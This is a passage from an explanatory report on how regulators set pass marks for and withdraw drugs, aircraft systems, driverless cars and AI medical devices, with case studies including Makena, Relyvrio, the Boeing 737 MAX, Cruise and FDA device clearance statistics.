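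Some of Makena's supporters had a better argument. Premature birth is a particular problem among Black women in the United States, and most of the women in the confirmatory trial were white Europeans, so these supporters argued that its result should not deprive Black American women of the only approved treatment. A difference in population can change a result, as it did for the invented hospital's alert tool. But the FDA's analysis of the 2003 trial found that the drug's effect was no different in Black women, and the confirmatory trial showed no sign of a benefit in any racial group.

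The advisers voted 14–1 against leaving Makena on the market while the company ran another trial. Witten, the FDA official who presided over the hearing, recommended withdrawal in January 2023. The agency ended the approval that April, 30 months after proposing to do so and 12 years after granting it. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the FDA had formally forced out a drug it had approved on promising early data. In earlier cases, the makers had given up once the FDA made clear it intended to order removal.

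Doctors had responded faster than the regulator. Covis told the hearing that use of the treatment had fallen by 45% since the trial's publication. But more than half of the earlier use continued, exposing patients to known risks such as blood clots for no demonstrated benefit.

### Relyvrio

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a fatal nerve disease, and patients live for a median of about two years after diagnosis. In CENTAUR, a trial of 137 patients, Amylyx's drug Relyvrio met its primary endpoint by slowing the loss of physical function. The FDA's reviewers accepted the result but did not find the trial very persuasive. In March 2022 the agency's advisers voted 6–4 that the evidence did not establish that the drug worked.

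Amylyx was already running a much larger trial, PHOENIX, with results due in 2024. Public Citizen (2022), a consumer group, urged the FDA to wait for those results. The agency considered looking at the trial's early data but decided against it, partly to protect the study's integrity, according to Citeline's *Early PHOENIX Data Would Not Have Aided Approval Decision On Amylyx’s Relyvrio*.

In September 2022 the FDA called its advisers back, and Dunn described two mistakes the agency could make. If it rejected a drug that worked, it could approve the drug after PHOENIX succeeded. If it approved a drug that did not work, it could use its legal power to withdraw the drug. He then asked Amylyx's two chief executives to say publicly whether they would withdraw the drug themselves if PHOENIX failed. Justin Klee replied that they would do what was right for patients, "which includes voluntarily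 removing the product from the market".

The advisers voted 7–2 in favour, and at least one said the promise had impressed him. The FDA gave Relyvrio full approval later that month. The promise had no legal force, and Gaffney notes that it appeared in neither the approval letter nor the FDA's review documents.

On 8 March 2024, Amylyx (2024) announced that PHOENIX, its 664-patient trial of Relyvrio, had missed its primary endpoint (p = 0.667). If the drug did nothing, a difference at least that large would occur about two times in three. The company said only that its plans "may include" withdrawing the drug. On 4 April, Amylyx (2024) closed it to new patients, offered it free to existing patients who wanted to continue, and announced that it would cut about 70% of its staff. Relyvrio had earned the company more than $380 million in 2023, and about 3,900 Americans were taking it at the end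 of that year, according to Pink Sheet.

The legal process took much longer. The company did not formally request withdrawal until February 2025, and the approval ended on 29 August 2025, according to FDA's *Amylyx Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of New Drug Application for RELYVRIO* (2025). This had little practical effect by then, because the company had stopped marketing the drug in October 2024.

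### Why did one removal take weeks and the other years?

Based on the law alone, one would have expected the opposite. Makena had accelerated approval, for which the FDA had an expedited withdrawal procedure. Relyvrio had full approval, and Fortune reported that the agency would have had no clear way to force it off the market quickly. Pink Sheet's *Amylyx’s ALS Pledge Vs. FDA’s Obscure Withdrawal Authority* pointed out that the FDA did have the power Dunn described, but had rarely used it, and that using it could involve a long hearing.

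The most obvious difference is that Amylyx had told regulators, patients and investors which trial would test its drug and what would happen if it failed, before anyone knew the result. Makena's original owner had accepted a compulsory trial but had not publicly committed to any action if it failed. When the trial did fail, the company had a legal right to contest the withdrawal, and its product was still earning money.

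Amylyx may have had other reasons not to fight to keep the drug on the market. It had less basis for an argument after PHOENIX, since the drug showed no significant effect even among patients who would have qualified for CENTAUR. Gaffney asks whether the company would have fought if some subgroup had appeared to benefit. Canada had also made its approval conditional on PHOENIX, so Amylyx was likely to lose that market anyway. The company was also testing the same drug for other diseases, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA.

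Two cases are too few to separate these causes. The promise probably helped, but it would be risky to depend on such a promise. Bryan Traynor, an FDA adviser, asked what would happen if a new chief executive declined to honour it. Makena changed owners during the dispute, so his worry was reasonable.

Gaffney proposes a more reliable version, in which a company would sign a withdrawal request before its drug is approved and the FDA would file it only if the confirmatory trial failed on agreed terms. Under existing rules such a request waives the right to a hearing, so the FDA could act much sooner. Negotiating the terms would be difficult, because companies and regulators often disagree about whether a trial with several endpoints has failed. Courts might also object that Congress never authorised the arrangement. But it would set the consequence of failure in advance, which Makena's test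 did not do.

### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022 Congress changed accelerated approval by passing the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. It can also set the trial's enrolment targets and completion date, according to the U.S. Code's *Expedited Approval of Drugs For Serious Or Life-Threatening Diseases Or Conditions*. The label must describe any uncertainty about the drug's benefits, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals.

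Starting the trial early makes sense because patients have little reason to risk a placebo once they can get the drug from a pharmacy. A patient representative at the Makena hearing said that if the drug were on the market, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial. But Makena's confirmatory trial began 15 months before the approval and still took almost nine years. The new enrolment targets might have helped more than the early start. The FDA could already withdraw a drug if the company did not pursue the trial with due diligence, and the reform specified that this includes meeting conditions the agency sets, such as enrolment targets.

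AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* lists three other grounds for withdrawal: the trial fails to verify the benefit, other evidence shows the drug to be unsafe or ineffective, or the company promotes the drug with false or misleading material. Before withdrawing a drug, the FDA must give the company an explanation, offer it a meeting, consider any written appeal and invite public comments. It must then publish a response to the comments and, if the company asks, convene its advisers. The law firm Troutman (2024) reports that Pepaxto, a cancer drug, was the first drug the FDA withdrew under this procedure.

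The new procedure is clearer than the old one and makes withdrawal easier, but a determined company still has several chances to delay. FDORA did not apply to Makena, because the FDA had already proposed that withdrawal. Its withdrawal procedure would not have covered Relyvrio either, because that drug had full approval. Even for accelerated approvals, withdrawal is not automatic, since the U.S. Code as of December 2025 provides only that the government "may" withdraw a drug whose confirmatory trial fails.

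### When the FDA relaxed the test

The FDA has sometimes approved drugs that failed the tests set for them in advance. In 1995 it approved riluzole for ALS after two trials had failed to show a significant effect on survival, their primary endpoint, under the pre-specified analysis. The agency decided a different method was more appropriate and ran new analyses after seeing the results. Its approval memo described the benefits as small and transient and the evidence as far from strong.

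Dunn defended this flexibility when he described the case in 2022. He argued that for a fatal disease with few treatments, the FDA should accept a higher risk of approving a useless drug to reduce the risk of rejecting a useful one. This is a reasonable argument for a lower threshold, but a weaker one for changing the analysis after the results are in, because the FDA could have chosen a more lenient threshold before the trials began.

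Riluzole stayed on the market, and doctors still prescribe it. When Dunn asked the advisers to consider Relyvrio, he cited the exception made for riluzole as a precedent, along with the FDA's approval of another ALS drug after a single trial of 137 patients.

The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm on a different measure from the one its main trials were designed to test. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 after an early analysis predicted failure, then argued from fuller data that one of them had succeeded. The FDA's advisers were unconvinced, but in 2021 the agency gave the drug accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, which served as a substitute measure for slower mental decline. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for Aduhelm outside clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024, before the confirmatory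 trial was finished, so it remained unclear whether Aduhelm slowed mental decline.

### Why drugs suit this kind of test

A drug stays the same while researchers test it. The injections in Makena's confirmatory trial had the same formulation as those in the 2003 trial, so the 2019 result still applied to the product on sale. A software supplier might have replaced its product many times over the same period.

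A drug also has a defined use. The FDA approved Makena for women who were pregnant with one baby and had already had a spontaneous premature birth, and the trial recruited women who fitted that description. Doctors can prescribe a drug for other purposes, but the company only has to prove that the drug works for its approved use.

The outcome is usually something that researchers can count. Covis and the FDA agreed on how many babies had been born early, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Function in ALS is harder to measure, but PHOENIX still used a standard rating scale at a fixed point, 48 weeks. An outcome that is easy to count is not necessarily the right one. Counting premature births in 2003 could not show whether Makena made babies healthier.

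Finally, one regulator controls legal sale in each country. The FDA (2023) withdrew Makena and eight generic versions on the same day. According to Pink Sheet's *Makena*, Covis had earlier offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily after a wind-down period, but the FDA's drug centre refused, partly because only a formal order would ensure that the generics left the market at the same time.

The order withdrawing Makena did not cut off all supply of the hormone. It did not recall stock already in pharmacies and clinics, and some pharmacies can mix their own versions. Covis argued that withdrawal would push patients towards these less closely regulated versions. Witten thought withdrawal might equally reduce demand for them, and that keeping an unproven drug approved was the wrong way to deal with the problem.

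## How do aviation and road vehicle rules handle performance targets and failure?

An acceptable airliner has almost no crashes, so aviation regulators set a much stricter numerical target than medicines regulators do. Manufacturers mostly use analysis to show that they meet it, because they can't count crashes in a trial the way Makena's sponsors could count early births in a trial of 1,700 women. Road regulators have traditionally tested brakes, lights and crash protection and left the driving to a licensed human, so they now have to decide how well a driverless car must drive.

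### From severity to probability

Before airlines can fly a new model, the regulator in the country that designed it must issue a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety rules. In the United States, this is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer lists the ways in which each system could fail and classifies each failure by its effects. The class then sets how often the failure may happen. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits for large aircraft:

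| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

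The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure comes from old accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system faults together. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the limit by 100.

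Nobody can test for a rate that low. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that the test would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies of the system running continuously. Engineers instead work out the rate from how often individual faults occur. Suppose a crash requires two faults. One is hidden and present at most a thousandth of the time, and the other occurs once in a million flight hours. If the faults are independent, they coincide at most once in a billion flight hours.

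Multiplying the probabilities of two faults is wrong if one event can cause both, so the manufacturer must look for shared causes. The design must also prevent any single failure from being catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability. The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines and says that meeting them may not be enough to show that a design is safe.

The calculation often depends on pilots too, because many failures are harmless if the crew responds correctly. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error. If pilots can recognise the warning and the response doesn't overload them, the manufacturer may assume they will respond correctly, even in an analysis that assigns a failure rate to every valve and sensor.

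### Assurance levels for software

Unlike wear in a valve, a programming error is there from the first day, and it does harm only when certain conditions arise, so engineers have no good way to calculate software's failure rate in advance. The FAA points out that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can list all the states it could be in. Regulators instead check how carefully the manufacturer developed the software.

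The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, has five levels based on how severe the effects of a failure could be: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or no effect on safety (E). Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. The higher levels also require more independent checking. A level A certificate shows that the developers did a great deal of prescribed work, but it contains no measured failure rate.

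Much of that work is tracing. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that at level A every requirement must lead to code and a test, and all code must lead back to a requirement. If an inspector finds code with no requirement behind it, the manufacturer has a problem even if the code works.

This is a demanding form of pre-specification, and it is good at catching software that doesn't do what its designers intended. It is much less useful when the designers intended the wrong thing, because software can meet every requirement and still crash an aircraft if one of those requirements rests on a false assumption.

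### Airworthiness directives and grounding

The FAA can still act on an aircraft design after certifying it. If it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect the aircraft, repair it or change how crews operate it, usually by a deadline. Airlines may not fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. When no adequate fix is available, the FAA can ground the whole fleet until there is one.

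The FAA can ground aircraft quickly. In January 2013 it grounded Boeing's 787 for about three months after two battery failures that killed nobody. In January 2024 it grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9s the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. By contrast, the drug Makena stayed on the market for four years after its failed trial.

There are fewer aircraft models than medicines for regulators to monitor, every crash is conspicuous, and investigators can usually establish the cause. But regulators must judge what counts as an "unsafe condition", with no equivalent of the one-in-a-billion limit to force a decision. In 2019, for example, regulators reached different conclusions about the same two crashes.

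### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing originally intended MCAS to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. During development, the company extended the software to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser more than four times as far at each activation. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and would do so again each time the pilot corrected it.

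Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, using an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the permitted probability would have been 10,000 times lower and a design that relied on one sensor would have been unacceptable.

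Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption. A US congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigation agency, found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the failed sensor that would cause it. In a real failure, the sensor would also set off several alarms, and the pilots would have to work out which one mattered.

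The FAA did not catch this, partly because it had delegated much of the work. US law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf, because it lacks the staff and detailed knowledge to check everything itself. By late 2016, Boeing's employees were handling 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, according to the US transport department's inspector general. FAA officials also had an incomplete picture of how powerful MCAS had become, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

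Boeing also had money at stake. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots moving from the older 737 needed simulator training. A more prominent MCAS might have led regulators to require that training.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had repeatedly activated MCAS. The aircraft had had the same problem on its previous flight, when the crew regained control with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

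Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that told airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing started work on a software fix. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Under the certification standard, a catastrophic failure must not be expected even once in that time. The aircraft failed this standard by the FAA's own estimate, but no rule required the agency to ground it as a result.

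On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from two MAX crashes to 346. The pilots had switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but they were flying too fast to move it by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS, the automatic flight-control software, pushed the nose down again.

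China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Indonesia followed within hours. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and then the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did the same. The FAA said that day that it had found no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents.

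China's regulator grounded the new model because it had crashed twice in similar ways within five months, while the FAA waited for evidence of a common cause. Waiting is reasonable if grounding a plane by mistake does about as much harm as grounding it too late. Here, an unnecessary week on the ground would have cost airlines money, while a third crash might have killed another 150 people or more.

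The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX return to service on 18 November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. Boeing had to change MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up. Airlines had to separate some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft once without passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX.

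Other regulators would normally have relied on the FAA's decision. This time EASA conducted its own test flights and waited until January 2021 to clear the aircraft, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023.

Delegation was not solely to blame. An FAA engineer with Boeing's documents might also have accepted the assumption of a four-second response, because it was consistent with the agency's own guidance. But Boeing chose the assumption, designed the tests of it, knew about the unfavourable result and stood to lose money if it changed. A regulator that delegates testing because it lacks expertise will also struggle to tell when the manufacturer has tested the wrong thing.

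Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that tightened oversight of delegated work. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements part of it by emphasising that manufacturers must document failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. Manufacturers should consult pilots and human-factors specialists about whether a crew will recognise a warning, and in complex cases may need to confirm this in a simulator. If they can't show that the crew will respond in time, they should change the system.

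### Why machine learning fits badly

MCAS was conventional software, and investigators could read the faulty requirement. The standards assume that engineers write down what the software should do before implementing it, but a neural network has no list of requirements for its parts. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a network's intended behaviour emerges from the examples it is trained on, and that nobody can trace one of its millions of numerical weights back to a requirement.

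Some of the usual software tests are also uninformative for neural networks. Developers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have run, because untested code might contain an error. In a neural network, every input passes through all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing about possible errors.

Engineers have two main ways around this. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the one that relies as little as possible on the learned component and surrounds it with simpler systems that can override it. This is difficult when those systems depend on perception. A system that stops a car from hitting a cyclist has to detect the cyclist, which may itself require machine learning.

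Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, show how well a guard can work when perception isn't part of the problem. They used simplified versions of a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots which way to turn or climb. The correct advice for every situation is stored in a table too large for current aircraft computers. They trained a small network to reproduce the table, checked its answer for every entry, and stored the entries it got wrong in a second, much smaller table. The aircraft would check the small table first and use the network only if the table had no entry for the situation.

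The best networks got at least 97% of the entries right, and the small table corrected the rest. The combined system for horizontal manoeuvres took up almost 1,000 times less space than the original table. It gives the right answer at every point in the original table, but not necessarily between points. The method requires a complete table of right answers, which nobody has for camera images of a runway in fog.

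The other approach gathers evidence about the learned component itself. So far this has worked only at the lower assurance levels. Christensen and colleagues cite work that fits machine learning into the existing process up to level C, including a system that reads runway signs. In the United States, Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. They deliberately chose a level D function, where the pilot can ignore bad advice, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

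### EASA's proposals

EASA has gone further than the FAA in writing general rules. In November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act, it published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. A second proposal will connect them to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

Under the 2025 proposal, a company would have to define the conditions in which its system is supposed to work, called the operational domain, and show that its training and test data represent them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that companies must also set measurable performance indicators and detect deviations once the system is in use. The system would not be allowed to keep learning in operation. Developers would retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled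 process, so that the version in the aircraft stays the one they tested.

EASA would also limit how critical a learned component can be. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote earlier EASA guidance that initially excluded levels A and B, the two levels for components whose failure could kill people. A joint American and European standards committee chose the same limit for its first standard on machine learning. The standard was expected in mid-2026, but Zietsman reports that by June the target was December.

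In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which is guidance and not yet law. The draft extends to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. In a paper for a conference that September, EASA (2026) said that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that regulators should ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Boeing's analysis of MCAS appears to have expected too much of pilots in such conditions.

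Aviation rules usually focus on failure, but one idea in the draft would also take safety benefits into account. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than normal. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. The argument for it is that a strict standard can keep a useful warning system out of the cockpit, and people may die without it. The danger is that the manufacturer would have to estimate the benefit before the system had much of a record, and would have an incentive to overstate it.

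EASA's caution has drawbacks, but the regulator can reasonably wait because airlines already have a very safe alternative in conventional software and two trained pilots. The case for waiting is weaker on the roads, where the alternative is a human driver.

### Self-certification and type approval for cars

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, and no agency approves a new car before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, which include precise tests for features such as brakes and airbags, and later buys and tests some of the vehicles. If a manufacturer discovers a safety defect, it must report the defect within five working days and repair the vehicles for free. If it refuses, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall.

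In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of car. An approved laboratory carries out or witnesses the tests, and an approval from one member state is valid in all of them. After Volkswagen's emissions cheating, the EU gave the European Commission the power to test cars already on sale, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

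Europe requires outside approval before a manufacturer can sell a vehicle, but the approval isn't fully independent. The manufacturer chooses which country to apply in and pays the laboratory, which gives the country's regulator and the laboratory some reason to be accommodating. The American system is quicker and relies on manufacturers' fear of recalls and lawsuits.

The difference between US and EU rules matters more for automated driving. The US federal standards contain no test of whether software drives well, so a company can put its system in a car that already meets the standards without showing NHTSA that it can handle a junction. State law largely determines whether the car may then carry passengers without a driver. The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The manufacturer must provide a safety case, and the approval authority must check it with tests.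 The rules initially limited sales to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles for judging this. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them.

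A careful and competent driver is a better benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Many people would want a much higher standard. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as saying that even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be "nowhere near good enough".

The Act specifies where a vehicle's safety is assessed, what it is compared with and who judges it, but sets no threshold. It doesn't specify how many collisions per million miles a careful and competent driver has, or how a company should prove that its vehicle has fewer. Insurance and police records mix careful drivers with careless ones, so somebody will have to construct a benchmark for careful drivers.

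It is clearer about responsibility. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that answers for how it drives, and withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and report on it every year. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find the cause, much as air accident investigators do. Ministers can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, for example if the vehicle no longer meets the self-driving test, but they do not have to, and the same is true of withdrawing accelerated approval for drugs.

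Most of this had yet to happen in 2026. The government planned to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027, after consulting on the safety principles. It brought forward a separate permit scheme for small driverless taxi and bus-like services, with pilots planned from spring 2026. Britain may therefore have passengers in driverless taxis before it has decided how to measure whether a vehicle drives as well as a careful and competent driver.

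### Cruise and Waymo

California had no such standard when it had to decide what to do about a failing driverless taxi service. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

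The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. It said the vehicles were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the department, Cruise had at first shown officials video that ended before the dragging. Bloomfield and Rushby think the company's poor initial response probably contributed to the harsh reaction.

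Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software behaved after a collision. It never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

The suspension took 22 days, which is fast compared with most of the withdrawals described so far. The department acted because every car in the fleet would repeat a specific dangerous behaviour, and because it had lost trust in the company supplying the evidence. It did not need to show that Cruise had a worse crash rate than human drivers, which one incident could not have shown. The department was able to suspend Cruise's permit, but NHTSA issues no permits and had to work through a recall.

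A recall of driverless software is often a software update, and the service may continue with little interruption. In December 2025 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. It had already updated the software in November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such incidents since the start of the school year and reported that some happened after Waymo had told it about software changes. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo declined.

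## How are AI medical devices tested, approved and removed?

The existing rule closest to the proposal is Germany's. Its public health insurers pay for some medical apps before anyone has shown that they help patients, but the maker must run a comparative trial by a deadline, and an app that fails loses this funding. The United States has far more AI devices and a weaker rule. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, had authorised more than 1,600 of them by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The agency let most of them onto the market because they resembled an older product.

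### Clearance by similarity

American companies have three main routes to market for a medical device:

| Route | Which devices | What the company must show | AI devices to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices similar to one already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device | 668 |
| De Novo | New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device | Safety and effectiveness, without relying on an earlier device | 20 |
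| Premarket approval | The highest-risk devices | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 3 |

The counts come from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covered 691 devices.

To use the 510(k) route, a company picks a device already on the market, called the predicate, and shows that its own product has the same intended purpose. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the product is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have qualified through its similarity to an older device, so a product can reach hospitals through a long chain of comparisons in which no company ran a trial with patients.

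The route has a sensible purpose, since the twentieth program that measures the same angle on the same kind of X-ray probably doesn't need its own clinical trial. The predicate also gives the FDA a comparator, but that comparator is only another product. If the older tool never helped patients, a new one can match its performance and still not help them.

Public documents suggest that testing is often limited. Only 368 of the 691 devices had a reported study design, and only six of those studies were randomised trials. For 95% of the devices, the documents didn't describe the patients' demographics. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports a formal trial for 8.6% of devices, a retrospective analysis (such as running the software on stored scans) for 68.6%, and no clinical testing for 22.8%. Stored scans are a reasonable way to test whether software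 can spot a fracture, because experts can establish the right answer, but they can't show what a surgeon will do with the software's answer.

Some software does not go through any of these routes. Congress excluded certain programs that support doctors' decisions from the legal definition of a medical device, and Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

### Numerical pass marks

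The FDA can apply a strict test when it chooses to. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The maker had enrolled 900 patients at ten primary-care sites and compared the system's results with those of an expert reading centre. Before the trial results were in, the maker had set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The system scored 87.2% and 90.7%.

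That trial had most parts of a complete criterion, including an outside judge, but it measured accuracy and did not test whether fewer people lost their sight.

Companies usually propose their own thresholds for a device, and the FDA decides case by case whether to accept them. Occasionally it publishes a threshold that every device of a given type must meet. Federal rules for one type of continuous glucose monitor specify how closely its readings must match a blood test. When the monitor shows low blood sugar, for example, more than 85% of readings must fall within 15 milligrams per decilitre of the blood test result, even after allowing for sampling error. A company can work out whether its monitor passes before it applies. Few AI devices have a published threshold like this, partly because they do so many different things.

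### Testing updates in advance

A company normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for software that its maker can improve with new data. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* looked at 69 image-reading AI devices on the US market by June 2022 and found eight products that companies had improved and resubmitted.

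In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called the predetermined change control plan, in the same law that reformed accelerated approval for drugs. In the plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release updates that comply with it without applying again.

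Suppose the maker of the invented hospital's alert tool wants to retrain it every year on recent patients. Its plan would permit that but not other changes, such as extending the tool to children. In the plan, the company would name the source of the new data, reserve a separate group of patients for testing, and set a pass mark, for instance 80% sensitivity overall and a loss of no more than two percentage points in any age group. If a new version misses the mark, the company may not release it under the plan.

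The wording of the pass mark matters. If "a loss of two points" is measured against the previous version, sensitivity for the oldest patients could fall from 80% to 70% over five updates that all passed. A fixed minimum for each group, like the preset minimums in the AEGIS scheme, would prevent this.

This is the most explicit requirement in American device regulation to set criteria in advance, but the criteria apply only to the new version. When an update fails, the old version stays on sale, even if its performance has been declining as patients and hospital practice change. A company could follow its plan for years while selling a product that no longer meets its original pass mark.

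### How many devices have shown a benefit to patients?

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tried to count the devices that had been tested for their effect on patients. For every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, they searched a database of medical papers for the device's name and maker together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also extracted trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, checked them by hand and looked for papers that reported the trials' results.

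The researchers linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve devices had results in the trial registry, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three (0.2%) had a trial whose primary endpoint mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Another 28 trials measured accuracy or another substitute for such outcomes, and three measured processes such as workflow. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

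The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, but a table in the paper lists four as retrospective. The number of prospective trials may therefore be 30.

The search probably missed some evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that it could not find companies' unpublished studies, did not systematically look for unregistered studies, and relied on FDA pages that were not always accessible. FDA summaries describe the evidence for clearance, so they are unlikely to mention trials that began later or were run in another country for other reasons. Still, even if ten times as many devices had outcome trials, they would make up only about 2% of the total.

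How bad this is depends on the device. Software that sharpens an image or saves a technician ten minutes doesn't obviously need a trial that measures deaths. The case for such a trial is much stronger when a tool is meant to change treatment. The review didn't separate devices by risk or by how independently they act, so we can't tell from it how many of the other 1,354 should have had one. It also didn't include devices without AI for comparison, and AI devices may be no worse than other medical devices.

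Abulibdeh and colleagues propose gathering evidence in three stages. Before clearance, a company would test its device on existing data from varied groups of patients. Around the time of clearance, it would run a study of at least 500 patients in normal clinical use, with safety and usability endpoints fixed beforehand. After clearance, it would run a trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centres to measure outcomes.

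The order is sensible, but the numbers are less convincing. Abulibdeh and colleagues defend the figure of 500 on the grounds that most existing trials are smaller, which doesn't show that 500 is enough. Even 2,000 may be too few for the outcomes they care about most. Researchers would need about 13,500 patients, for example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4%. Abulibdeh and colleagues also concede that software may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. They want insurers to tie payment to demonstrated benefit, but they don't propose that a device must leave the market if it fails the last trial.

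### Recalls

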